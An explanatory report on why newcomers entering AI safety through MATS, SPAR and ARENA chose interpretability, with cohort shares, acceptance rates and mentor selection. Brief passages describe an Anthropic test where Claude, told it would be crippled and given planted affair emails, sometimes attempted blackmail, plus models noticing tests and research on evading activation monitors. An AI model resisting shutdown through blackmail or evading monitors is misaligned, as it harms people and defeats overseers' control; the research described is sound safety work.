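# Why newcomers to AI safety research chose interpretability: training programs and career incentives

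## What are these training programs, and what is interpretability research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems capable enough to escape the control of the people who run them. Since about 2021, short training programs have appeared for students, scientists and engineers who want to enter the field. Most pair each newcomer with an experienced researcher for a project of about three months. From about 2022, many of the people who entered through these programs worked on interpretability, the branch of the field in which researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings.

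### What interpretability researchers do

A large language model is a neural network, a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic training process sets these numbers as the network learns to predict text. Engineers can read every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. To find out, interpretability researchers record the values the network computes while processing a text (its activations), look for patterns that match a concept or a step of reasoning, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes.

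An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates interpretability research. Researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. To get to the euro, the model goes through an intermediate step, "France", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains in a survey of interpretability methods how the researchers found that step. For a word such as "France", they calculated which change in the model's activations would do most to make it output the word, then averaged the result over many prompts. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations that represents the word. When Claude processed the Eiffel Tower question, the direction for "France" became active partway through the network. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "China", Claude answered as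 if the tower were in China.

The swap makes the finding persuasive. A pattern that appears whenever France is relevant could be a by-product of some other process, but if replacing the pattern changes the answer, it helped produce that answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that seeks this kind of causal knowledge by trying to identify the internal features and computations that produce a behaviour.

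Interpretability also includes tools that detect something in a model without explaining the computation behind it, such as linear probes. To build a probe for cats, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats. They then check how closely the activations on a new text point in the same direction. Anthropic used a linear probe to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was in a test, and found that it did so between 8 and 17% of the time.

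Interpretability relates to safety most clearly when an internal pattern affects dangerous behavior. In another Anthropic test described by Astral Codex Ten, researchers led Claude to expect that someone was about to cripple it and planted emails revealing that this person was having an affair. Strengthening a pattern associated with desperation made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail, while strengthening one associated with calm made it more likely to accept the decision.

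### What else a newcomer could work on

Interpretability competes for newcomers with several other areas. Evals test what a model can do or tends to do, usually from its outputs alone. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work too long or difficult for people to check directly. Control research assumes that a model may be working against its operators, and designs monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage. Theory is mathematical and conceptual work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), based on first principles instead of experiments. MATS, the best known of the training programs, describes governance research as the study of how people govern advanced AI and how they should.

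These areas differ a good deal in size. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that more than 80% of full-time technical researchers do empirical work, meaning hands-on experiments with models. The figure is one person's, but it fits what the programs offer. For a newcomer who could program, the realistic alternatives to interpretability were mostly other kinds of experimental work, in evals, control and the more practical parts of scalable oversight.

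The boundaries between them are also unclear. Astral Codex Ten classifies linear probes as mechanistic interpretability, though they reveal little mechanism. The researcher Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, takes what MATS's *Summer 2026* page calls a pragmatic approach to interpretability. That includes methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as reading and editing its chain of thought, the text it writes on the way to an answer. SPAR, a part-time program, listed one spring 2026 project under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The project aimed to find the internal signatures of deception and halt a harmful action before the model carried it out. Careful counts of interpretability researchers can differ depending on how they treat cases like these.

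### The usual route in

The *Roadmap* lays out a series of steps towards a research job. It starts with introductory courses of five or six days from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches the basics of AI safety and turns few people away. Next comes about a month of engineering practice, then one or more part-time research projects, then a full-time paid fellowship, often with an extension. The whole process takes several months if all goes well and a year or more in the median case.

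Two sorts of newcomers take these programs: scientists from physics, mathematics or cognitive science, who know how to do research but have written little code, and software engineers, who can code but have done little research. Each program also helps prepare people for the next. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that technical applicants complete the curriculum of ARENA, the main engineering bootcamp, and MATS (2026) describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows the field about as well as a BlueDot graduate. But many people skip programs or repeat them. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 class had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

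ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week program in London that spends one week on mechanistic interpretability. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 class, up from about 370 for the previous class, and 27 people started, just under 5% of applicants. The program is free and covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which also lists another class for October and November. ARENA reaches more people than those who attend, because its teaching material is free online and many fellowship mentors assume that applicants already know it.

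SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is far larger and much less intensive. Its fellows, whom it calls mentees, are unpaid and work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. The program has grown quickly, from 80 projects with 309 mentees in autumn 2025 to more than 130 projects offered for spring 2026. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, then reported 6,000 applications for a single round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

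Because of that growth, the acceptance rate of about 20% that guides to the field still repeat is out of date. It comes from autumn 2025 and describes people who applied to three to five projects. The rate was 13% for those who applied to one or two and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. If the 6,000 applications came from 6,000 people, the overall rate is now closer to one in ten.

MATS is among the most advanced of these programs. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 or 12 weeks, depending on the season, mostly in Berkeley, with some in London. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and in the autumn MATS moved to three cohorts a year. According to an unsigned MATS selection analysis, about 2,200 people applied for the summer places, so a little over 5% were admitted. MATS doesn't require earlier experience in AI safety, but admittedly anecdotal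 evidence in the *Roadmap* suggests that the median person entering a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent.

The pay is good for a student but modest for a software engineer. MATS offered $5,000 a month for its 10-week cohort in autumn 2026 and offers $6,400 a month for the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027. Both cohorts also get housing, meals and travel, and technical fellows in the January cohort can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Other full-time fellowships offer comparable pay. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months. Anthropic's program accepted 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025.

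After the first three months, MATS fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, now paid at $7,680 a month. Roughly 80% of applicants succeed, and about three-quarters of each cohort continues, so MATS estimates that about 60% of the time people spend in the program falls in the extension. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the work done in the first 12 weeks, so a first project has to show promise by then but does not have to be finished.

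Programs differ in how their admissions process matches fellows to research subjects. SPAR applicants choose from projects that mentors have proposed, and each mentor picks from the people who applied. MATS applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Governance, and then rank streams, which are research agendas whose mentors take on a group of fellows. The mentors also rank the applicants, and a matching process combines the two lists.

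Most people have therefore settled on a subject before the first day. The main exception is a large shared stream at MATS, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the opening week, and fellows try some out before stating a preference. Either way, a fellow's subject depends on what mentors offered and whom they accepted, as well as on what the fellow wanted.

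### From SERI MATS to MATS

MATS began in late 2021 as a narrower program, a trial called ML Alignment Theory Scholars run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to the survival of humanity. That December, SERI wrote that the goal was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. One of the organisers explained in a comment that alignment theory meant reasoning from first principles "rather than running actual experiments".

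The program had one mentor, Evan Hubinger. The organisers asked the mentors of an introductory course to name promising participants, interviewed the nominees, and paid those they chose for six weeks at ten hours a week. During those weeks, the scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of research. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original work on problems from a list that Hubinger had also written.

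This is why older documents call the program "SERI MATS". The name appears in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, Open Philanthropy's record of about $1 million in grants for the second cohort. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still described MATS as SERI's program when it funded the fourth cohort. In a later grant of $2.6 million, it left out SERI and called the program "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". SERI had set up the program to train theorists, and Open Philanthropy had first described it as mentorship in AI alignment. In the later grant, the foundation added interpretability and governance to that description. MATS now describes itself as independent.

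SERI also ran its own summer research fellowship, which is easy to confuse with MATS because its 2022 round also took place in Berkeley. The fellowship covered biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change as well as AI safety (SERI, 2022), and by 2025 it was open only to Stanford students. It is a separate program and doesn't affect the figures for MATS.

### Why interpretability?

Newcomers may have chosen interpretability to help their careers, because they wanted projects that fit into three months, results they could publish soon, skills that other machine learning employers would value, and a field with job openings. Or the training programs may have steered them toward it through the mentors they recruited and the material they taught. Or the newcomers may simply have thought interpretability was the most important or most interesting work they could do.

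The programs' own materials give some support to each view. MATS advises people who mainly want an academic credential or a line on a résumé to reconsider applying, which suggests that some people apply for those reasons. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* advertises career opportunities and quotes a former mentee who called SPAR the "foot in the door" that people need when they move into research. ARENA selects applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue safety over general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

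One person can also have all of these motives at once. Someone who believes in interpretability may still choose it over control research because a mentor had a place free, or because a paper by the spring would help with the next application. Asking people why they chose interpretability will not separate these motives cleanly, so much of the evidence has to come from how many newcomers chose it over time, and whether that number changed when the availability of mentors and jobs or the reputation of the research changed.

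## How large a share of newcomers worked on interpretability, and how has it changed?

Interpretability's share of newcomers peaked in the winter of 2023–24, when interpretability made up almost half of the research at MATS, and has fallen since. By summer 2025 it made up about a sixth of MATS projects. In spring 2026, about a seventh of SPAR projects were on mechanistic interpretability.

The size of the rise and fall is uncertain because the programs counted different things at different times. Some figures are shares of talks, others are shares of fellows or projects, and some cover only mechanistic interpretability.

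| Cohort | Basis of the figure | Interpretability | Largest other area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | Final projects, with overlapping categories | About 20% (mechanistic only) | Evals and demonstrations, about 33% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Talks, with overlapping categories | 52% (mechanistic only: 37%) | — |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | Evals and demonstrations, 18% |
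| MATS, summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% | Oversight and control, 27% |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by their mentor's track | 23% | Oversight and control, 31% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | Posters, by track | 15% | Oversight and control, 30% |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Projects on offer, with overlapping tags | 14% (mechanistic only) | Alignment, evals and control, about 42% |

### The peak in the winter of 2023–24

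The earliest figure comes from MATS's fourth cohort, in summer 2023, when 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the cohort for MATS, categorized the projects that fellows presented at the closing symposium. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evals or demonstrations that a model can behave dangerously. Some projects belonged to several categories and some fellows' work wasn't presented, so these shares only roughly reflect what the 60 fellows worked on.

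These figures also exclude interpretability work that was not mechanistic. The next cohort gave about 1.4 talks on interpretability of any kind for each talk on mechanistic interpretability. If the same ratio held in summer 2023, about 28% of projects were on interpretability, still a smaller share than evals and demonstrations.

Interpretability was the main research area in the winter MATS cohort of 63 fellows, and interpretability talks filled the first day of the two-day symposium. MATS published three different figures for interpretability's share of the cohort (52%, 37% and 44%), which could all be correct.

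Of the same set of talks, 52% featured interpretability of some kind and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. The 44% is a share of fellows' research. MATS listed it beside 18% for evals and demonstrations and 17% for oversight and control, as parts of a whole, so it seems to have assigned each fellow's work to a single area. A talk can feature more than one area. For example, a talk on training a probe to catch a model lying could feature both interpretability and control, while a count that allows one area per person might put the same work under control alone. Joint talks also affect the comparison, because two fellows who present together give one talk but count as two people.

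The 44% figure is the most useful one for a question about newcomers because it comes closest to a count of people. It amounts to about 28 of the 63 fellows. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, so the full cohort equalled more than a tenth of the field.

Even the 44% figure leaves out people who tried interpretability but did not become fellows. Neel Nanda chose fellows that winter through about a month of remote training in mechanistic interpretability, which ended in a research sprint. Thirty people started the training and ten went on to the main program. Counting the other 20 would raise interpretability's share to about 58%.

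### A smaller share from 2024

For summer 2024, MATS planned for interpretability to remain the largest area of fellows' research, at 35%, followed by oversight and control at 27% and evals and demonstrations at 17%. Interpretability was also the most popular interest among 1,331 fellow applicants and 54 mentor applicants for that cohort or the next. A stated interest is weak evidence of what someone would choose, since applicants can easily express several.

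MATS set the 35% as a target after deciding to reduce interpretability's share. The share of fellows in interpretability is some guide to what newcomers wanted to do, but from the winter of 2023–24 it also depends on how many interpretability places MATS chose to offer.

The share of mentors working on interpretability in summer 2024 also depends on how the field is defined. One mentor estimated that 11 of the 39 mentors (28%) worked on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 the winter before. The mentor excluded three people whom MATS had listed under interpretability, themselves among them, judging that their work was not interpretability in a narrow sense. Including those three would raise the share to 36%.

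MATS cut interpretability's share further in the winter of 2024–25, a change it describes as deliberate. MATS sorted fellows into five tracks based on their mentor's track, and counted 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) in interpretability, compared with 24 in oversight and control and 17 in evals. Interpretability researchers were still the largest group among mentor applicants, at 28%, but made up only 18% of those accepted. Their share of fellows was higher than their share of mentors because they took about 2.6 fellows each, compared with an average of 2.0 across all mentors.

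By summer 2025, interpretability had dropped to third place among MATS tracks. Of the 71 posters on the program's symposium list (MATS, 2025), 21 were in oversight and control, 14 in evals and 11 in interpretability. Sixteen of the cohort's 98 fellows appear on the interpretability posters, and eight of them worked with Nanda.

These tracks match the definition of interpretability only loosely. One poster in the interpretability track was about using simple tools built around a language model to find biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Its summary doesn't mention studying model internals, while at least four posters in other tracks involved them. In one, a fellow used probes to find how a model represents itself, and in another, a fellow tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Moving these five posters to where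 they seem to belong would give interpretability 14 of the 71 posters, or 20%. The true share that summer was probably between 15 and 20%, less than half the peak share.

Many of the people in these counts were new to interpretability as well as to MATS. Nanda reported in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that five of the eight fellows in the summer 2025 stream had little earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability. For the next round, Nanda planned to give about 32 people five weeks of online training and keep about eight. A count of fellows excludes many newcomers who spend a month on the subject and then leave it or continue elsewhere.

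### What the 2026 figures can show

MATS no longer has an interpretability track. The current track list on MATS's *Summer 2025* page puts most interpretability under Empirical, along with evals and control. For the summer 2026 cohort, 1,683 of 2,203 applicants selected Empirical, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). It doesn't include a count of how many of them wanted to work on interpretability.

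The streams that people applied to in the final stage of selection are a better guide. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) sorts most of the empirical streams into groups:

| Group of streams | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 |
| Dangerous-capability evals | 11 | 699 | 60 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 |

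Interpretability attracted almost as many applicants as the other two groups, even though it had fewer streams. This is evidence of continuing interest, but it doesn't show that most newcomers preferred interpretability, because applicants could apply to as many streams as they liked and many appear in two or three of these groups.

It is also hard to turn the 604 into a percentage, because MATS puts the number of people who reached the final stage at 804, while its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026) puts it at 1,059. Interpretability's share is 75% of the smaller total or 57% of the larger. Both percentages measure how many applicants were willing to work on interpretability, and the shares for evals and for control and oversight are higher.

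The number of candidates mentors ranked is closer to the number who would do the work. Mentors ranked 189 people across all subjects, 41 of them (22%) in interpretability streams. That leaves out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process. Thirteen of Nanda's 23 trainees received an offer or a waitlist place, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026), though some may have come through other streams. If all 13 were additional interpretability candidates, the share would rise to 29%.

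Perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the candidates mentors wanted in summer 2026 were being considered for interpretability. The share of fellows who work on it could differ, because a third of the ranked candidates got no offer and some of those who did had offers from more than one kind of stream. Fellows in the large shared stream could also end up in any of several areas, since the subjects MATS lists include control, oversight and model internals.

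SPAR's figures are shares of the projects on offer, so they reflect what mentors proposed more than what newcomers chose. For spring 2026, SPAR counted 18 mechanistic interpretability projects among more than 130, compared with about 58 on alignment, evals and control and about 45 on policy. Some projects fall into more than one category, so the counts for all categories add up to 166.

Interpretability's share of the full list of 137 SPAR projects depends heavily on how overlapping tags are counted. Nineteen projects (14%) have the tag for mechanistic interpretability, but only seven (5%) have no other tag. Another six have the tag for developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Two of those six are about why a model's calculations vary from one run or machine to another, which has little to do with interpreting the model. At least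 four projects have neither tag but rely on a model's internals, including one to develop interpretability methods for models that reason in numbers instead of words. Counting all projects with either tag, removing those two and adding these four gives about 27 projects, or a fifth of the list.

The growth of other subjects has also lowered interpretability's share at SPAR, which happens even if no mentor or newcomer abandons interpretability. For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on AI policy, and noted that policy's share had grown substantially. The spring 2026 round was the first to include biosecurity. Without the policy and biosecurity projects, the 19 projects tagged as mechanistic interpretability make up between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining spring 2026 projects.

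### Disproportionate compared with what?

Whether newcomers worked on interpretability in disproportionate numbers depends on whom they are compared with, and the simplest comparison is with people already employed in the field. In a 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations, those still active have about 620 full-time staff. The ten categorised under interpretability employ 122 of them, or 20%.

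This 20% is a rough estimate, because the list gives each organisation only one category. It puts all 40 staff listed for Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. Google DeepMind's 30 are under miscellaneous, even though Nanda leads an interpretability team there. Without Anthropic, the share falls to 14%. The list also misses safety researchers outside dedicated organisations and undercounts some inside them. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed.

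Even allowing for such errors, the 44% at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 was far above interpretability's share of staff. The gap was probably wider at the time than a comparison with 2025 suggests, because six of the ten interpretability organisations, with 57 of the 122 staff, started in 2024.

The later cohorts are much closer to the staff share. The list covers only technical work, so the figures here exclude fellows who worked on governance. Interpretability accounted for 26% of technical fellows in winter 2024–25 and between 17 and 22% of technical posters in summer 2025.

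Comparing newcomers with job openings instead of existing staff could give a different answer, because newcomers need vacancies. Interpretability teams might employ a fifth of the field and still have too few openings for a fifth of newcomers if they grew slowly or hired mostly experienced researchers.

Comparisons with other research areas depend on how the programs divide them. Interpretability was clearly the largest area at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. A year later it was behind oversight and control, a track that combines two areas researchers often treat as separate. If that track's 24 fellows were split fairly evenly between the two, interpretability's 18 would again have been the largest group. In summer 2025, splitting oversight and control would not have put interpretability first, because evals alone had more posters.

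There is good evidence that newcomers disproportionately chose interpretability at MATS in winter 2023–24, and they probably did in summer 2024 too, if that cohort turned out roughly as planned. It is doubtful that they did in summer 2023, when evals and demonstrations were more common, and the figures start too late to test 2022. Since late 2024, the share of MATS fellows working on interpretability has been close to the share of technical staff who do, or a little above it. The share among SPAR's technical projects in spring 2026 was similar.

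## Did newcomers choose interpretability, or did the programs steer them to it?

At MATS, the share of fellows working on interpretability depended mainly on how many places the program gave to interpretability mentors. Applicants far outnumbered places, so stronger interest in a subject mostly led to more rejections. But many applicants wanted to work on interpretability, and they kept applying after MATS cut the number of places. Some of their interest probably came from the programs' own courses and trial projects.

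### How a MATS fellow comes to a topic

MATS decides what research it will support before mentors choose any fellows. It selects the mentors and decides how many fellows each can take, and the mentors then pick their own fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" because its staff are not experts in every subject and rely on researchers to judge one another and the applicants.

For winter 2023–24, when interpretability's share peaked, MATS's executive team chose the mentors. The team considered how much each research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the mentor would do without MATS. Money was short, so most mentors got fewer fellows than they wanted. MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. For example, an experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a new mentor got a first, but not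 necessarily an eighth.

The mentors then chose from 429 applicants, usually by setting demanding questions or tasks. They accepted about 15%, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Another hundred applicants for interpretability that winter would probably not have changed the number of interpretability fellows.

Applicants to MATS have gained some influence over their placement since summer 2024. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for that summer's cohort explained that mentors sent MATS a ranked list of applicants, and MATS invited people from the top until the places ran out. MATS now also considers how applicants rank the streams. This helps people get the place they want most, but it doesn't create more places in a popular subject.

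The same applicant got the impression that mentors cared most about machine learning research close to their own interests, and much less about other experience. If that is typical, people who happen to learn interpretability first will be most likely to be accepted by an interpretability mentor, even if they would now prefer to work on something else.

Once admitted, fellows usually work within their mentor's agenda. In a MATS survey of the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most commonly shaped the fellow's project, and some assigned a topic or offered a list. According to MATS, the mentors of one cybersecurity stream in summer 2026 set the direction of each project themselves, while other mentors planned to agree on a topic with the fellow.

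### One large stream

Because mentors take different numbers of fellows, a single mentor's stream can noticeably change interpretability's share of a cohort. Neel Nanda had 10 of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, far more than most mentors. Without his stream, interpretability's share would have been about 34% (18 of 53 fellows) instead of 44%. If MATS had given those ten places to mentors in other subjects, the share would have been 29%.

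Nanda has a separate admissions process, which introduces many more people to interpretability than the stream can take. In the round that opened in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then wrote up what they had learned. Nanda planned to invite about 32 of them to a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation (talks, reading and small projects) followed by a two-week research sprint, done full time in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would go on to 12 weeks of in-person research, working in pairs on a paper and meeting Nanda for an hour and a half each week.

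The next round, for the summer 2026 cohort, had the same structure and size. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a deadline of December 23. Applications for all other MATS streams opened only in late December, so people eager to join MATS could start on an interpretability problem before they could apply to any other stream.

Most participants in the online phase do not get a place in Nanda's stream, but many continue with interpretability. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of those without a place found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If that round was the usual size, about 24 people missed out, so at least a third of them still worked on a paper.

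Other interpretability mentors also recruit from this group. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind, ran a separate MATS stream in summer 2026 and planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda didn't take. Nanda had planned to take about eight trainees that season, and Conmy's stream may be one reason why more of them than that received an offer or a waitlist place.

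There is some evidence that the trial itself draws people into the subject. Nanda encourages people who are unsure whether mechanistic interpretability interests them to apply, because the task will help them find out. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. A trainee from summer 2023 finished the five weeks eager to do more and kept following the field. Another, from the winter before, didn't get a place but found the training useful for deciding whether to pursue interpretability long term. MATS published both accounts as testimonials, so they are probably more favourable than a typical trainee's account.

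But most applicants must already have some interest, since the task takes at least a day and a half of work. In winter 2023–24, another 14 people joined the online training knowing they could not go on to the main program, which suggests they valued the training for its own sake. As far as MATS knew, none of them completed the research sprint.

The process probably does more to keep people in interpretability than to attract them to it. After five weeks, a trainee who was only curious at the start has a project, a collaborator and some skill, all of which help with their next application in interpretability. MATS described this training phase as unique among its streams, so someone equally curious about evals or control had no similar way to start.

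### What ARENA teaches

ARENA's timetable doesn't obviously favour interpretability. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spend one week on transformers (the type of network behind language models) and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), and one on evals. They spend the fifth week on a final project. Interpretability comes first but gets no more time than reinforcement learning or evals.

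It has nevertheless been the most popular part of the course overall. ARENA asked everyone who finished its last three classes to name their favourite part:

| Class | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evals | Basics | Final project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| January–February 2026 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| May–June 2026 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3* |
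| Total (82 people) | 32 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

*Includes careers activities.

Evals are the closest comparison, because reinforcement learning is more a general training method than an area of safety research. More than five times as many people preferred interpretability as preferred evals. The quality of the teaching may explain part of that gap. In the latest class, participants often told ARENA that the evals exercises were less polished and gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. They estimated that learning the evals material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 weeks for interpretability. People may have preferred the interpretability week because it taught them more, rather than because they wanted to specialise in it.

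The subjects of final projects would be a better sign of what people chose to pursue, but ARENA's reports on these classes don't list them.

ARENA also introduces participants to researchers who could later become their mentors. In the January class, all three guest speakers on interpretability came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team: Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder. Nanda and Conmy were both MATS mentors for that summer's cohort. Evals had a similar connection, though, because Marius Hobbhahn of the evals organisation Apollo Research spoke to all three classes and had advised MATS on which mentors to accept.

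ARENA made the largest expansion of its teaching material just after the January class, mostly outside the interpretability week. A new chapter on alignment science has five sets of exercises, on topics such as why training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. ARENA also added material on AI control and on newer forms of reinforcement learning. The interpretability week grew too, with exercises on linear probes, on models that answer questions about another model's activations, and on tracing how internal features lead to an output.

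Participants' requests have also changed. In autumn 2025, some told ARENA that interpretability deserved two weeks. In summer 2026, one asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting. That class's most common requests for new material were for coding with AI agents, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and more on control. The classes are small, but the requests suggest that newcomers notice changes in the field and don't simply want more of what they have been taught.

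### Why MATS took fewer interpretability mentors

After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and increase that of evals, scalable oversight and control. It thought interpretability was over-represented, though it recognised that the subject was still popular with applicants and potential mentors.

MATS wanted to support a variety of research approaches, so the value of adding a mentor depended on which mentors it already had. It also worried that, because its cohorts were large relative to the field, supporting too many mentors with a similar approach might unintentionally change the field's composition. It did not argue that interpretability research had failed.

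MATS also changed how it chose mentors. For winter 2024–25, it recruited 12 outside advisors, who scored potential mentors out of ten and recommended how many fellows each should have. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged seven or more. It also accepted some who averaged between five and seven, partly to make the research more varied. The 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have about 80.

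Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate of any group:

| Mentor's track | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evals | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency (theory of goal-directed systems) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

At the average acceptance rate of 44%, ten or eleven interpretability mentors would have got in instead of seven. The low rate wasn't due to a lack of interpretability researchers among the advisors. Six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, as many as worked on control, and Nanda was one of them. (Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS did not count their ratings of themselves.)

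More likely, MATS had less reason to accept an interpretability researcher with a middling score because it already had plenty of good ones. The advisors may also have rated the interpretability applicants lower on average. In either case, MATS intended the smaller share.

MATS can't freely choose its mix of research, however, because the mix also depends on who is willing to mentor. When MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, only one was interested. Before the 2024 cohorts it contacted 25 more, and seven expressed interest. MATS thought other fellowships were already using many of the available governance mentors, and that its association with technical alignment might put some people off. Interpretability may have been so prominent at the peak partly because its researchers were unusually willing to take on fellows.

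By contrast, the ERA fellowship planned at about the same time for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or related technical questions. Its applicants may have had different interests from the start, but the difference shows how much a program's priorities can affect what its fellows study.

### How far can supply and demand be separated?

The best evidence that applicants themselves wanted interpretability is that they kept applying for it after MATS cut back on it. In 2026, interpretability streams still drew almost as many applicants as control and oversight streams. A loss of interest would probably have shown up in those applications, so MATS's decisions likely caused most of the fall in interpretability's share of fellows.

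By 2026, however, interpretability places at MATS don't seem to have been much scarcer, relative to demand, than places in other subjects. Mentors ranked about 7% of applicants to interpretability streams, compared with about 9% for evals and 9% for control and oversight. These figures leave out Nanda's stream, and that omission could easily account for the difference.

It is less clear why the share was so high in the first place. MATS had many interpretability mentors and gave one of them ten places, but the subject was popular with applicants at the time. Because every subject had too few places, we can't tell from the mix of fellows whether MATS was responding to that popularity or would have made the same choices anyway.

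Applicants' interests also partly reflect what programs have offered before. Someone who wanted to study governance in 2023 had little reason to apply to MATS, so its data wouldn't include that person's preference. A commenter on MATS's review of the winter cohort argued that MATS has a lot of influence over its fellows' interests, since it selects both mentors and fellows. In the same discussion, a MATS organiser acknowledged that fellows' wish to continue with their research agenda might be a selection effect, because they had faced strong competition to work on it.

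Newcomers who choose interpretability can also add to the supply of mentors several years later. Conmy was Nanda's fellow and went on to mentor fellows of his own, and others may later do the same. Earlier newcomers' choices may already have affected what MATS could offer by winter 2024–25, when so many interpretability researchers applied to be mentors.

Fellows in the large shared stream at MATS choose a project only after they arrive, so their choices could be a better test of what newcomers want. They still choose from what mentors offer, but they no longer have to guess which subject will get them admitted. If they asked for interpretability projects more often than the number of pitches would predict, that would be much stronger evidence than the number who applied.

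## Why does an interpretability project fit into three months?

An interpretability project can fit into three months because newcomers study a model that someone else has already trained. They need little computing power and no access to a company's systems, and many experiments give a result within minutes. But researchers can run some evals just as quickly, and AI coding agents have sped up experiments in every area. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to choose interpretability in 2026 than it was in 2023.

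### What makes a project short

A feedback loop is the time between trying a research idea and learning whether it worked. Researchers who train models have to wait for training to finish, which can take from minutes to months. Reading a trained model's activations takes about as long as running the model on a piece of text.

In his 2025 guide for beginners, Neel Nanda starts them on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that runs on a free online service. For later projects, they can rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and study open models with up to about nine billion adjustable numbers. Nanda warns beginners against projects that need a lot of computing, such as training their own large interpretability tools.

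Free software does much of the routine work. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, lets people read and change a small model's activations with a few lines of code. Another library, nnsight, works better on large models, and its makers host some that users can access, including one with 405 billion parameters. The website Neuronpedia maps the internal features that led a model to an output.

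Newcomers don't have to invent a research problem either. Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in the field's early days, and he gives applicants to his MATS stream a newer list. One early suggestion was to work out how a single-layer model predicts that "Prize" is likely to follow "Nobel Peace". Such lists save a lot of time because learning to think of good research ideas takes many months, far longer than the hours people need to learn to write and debug experiments.

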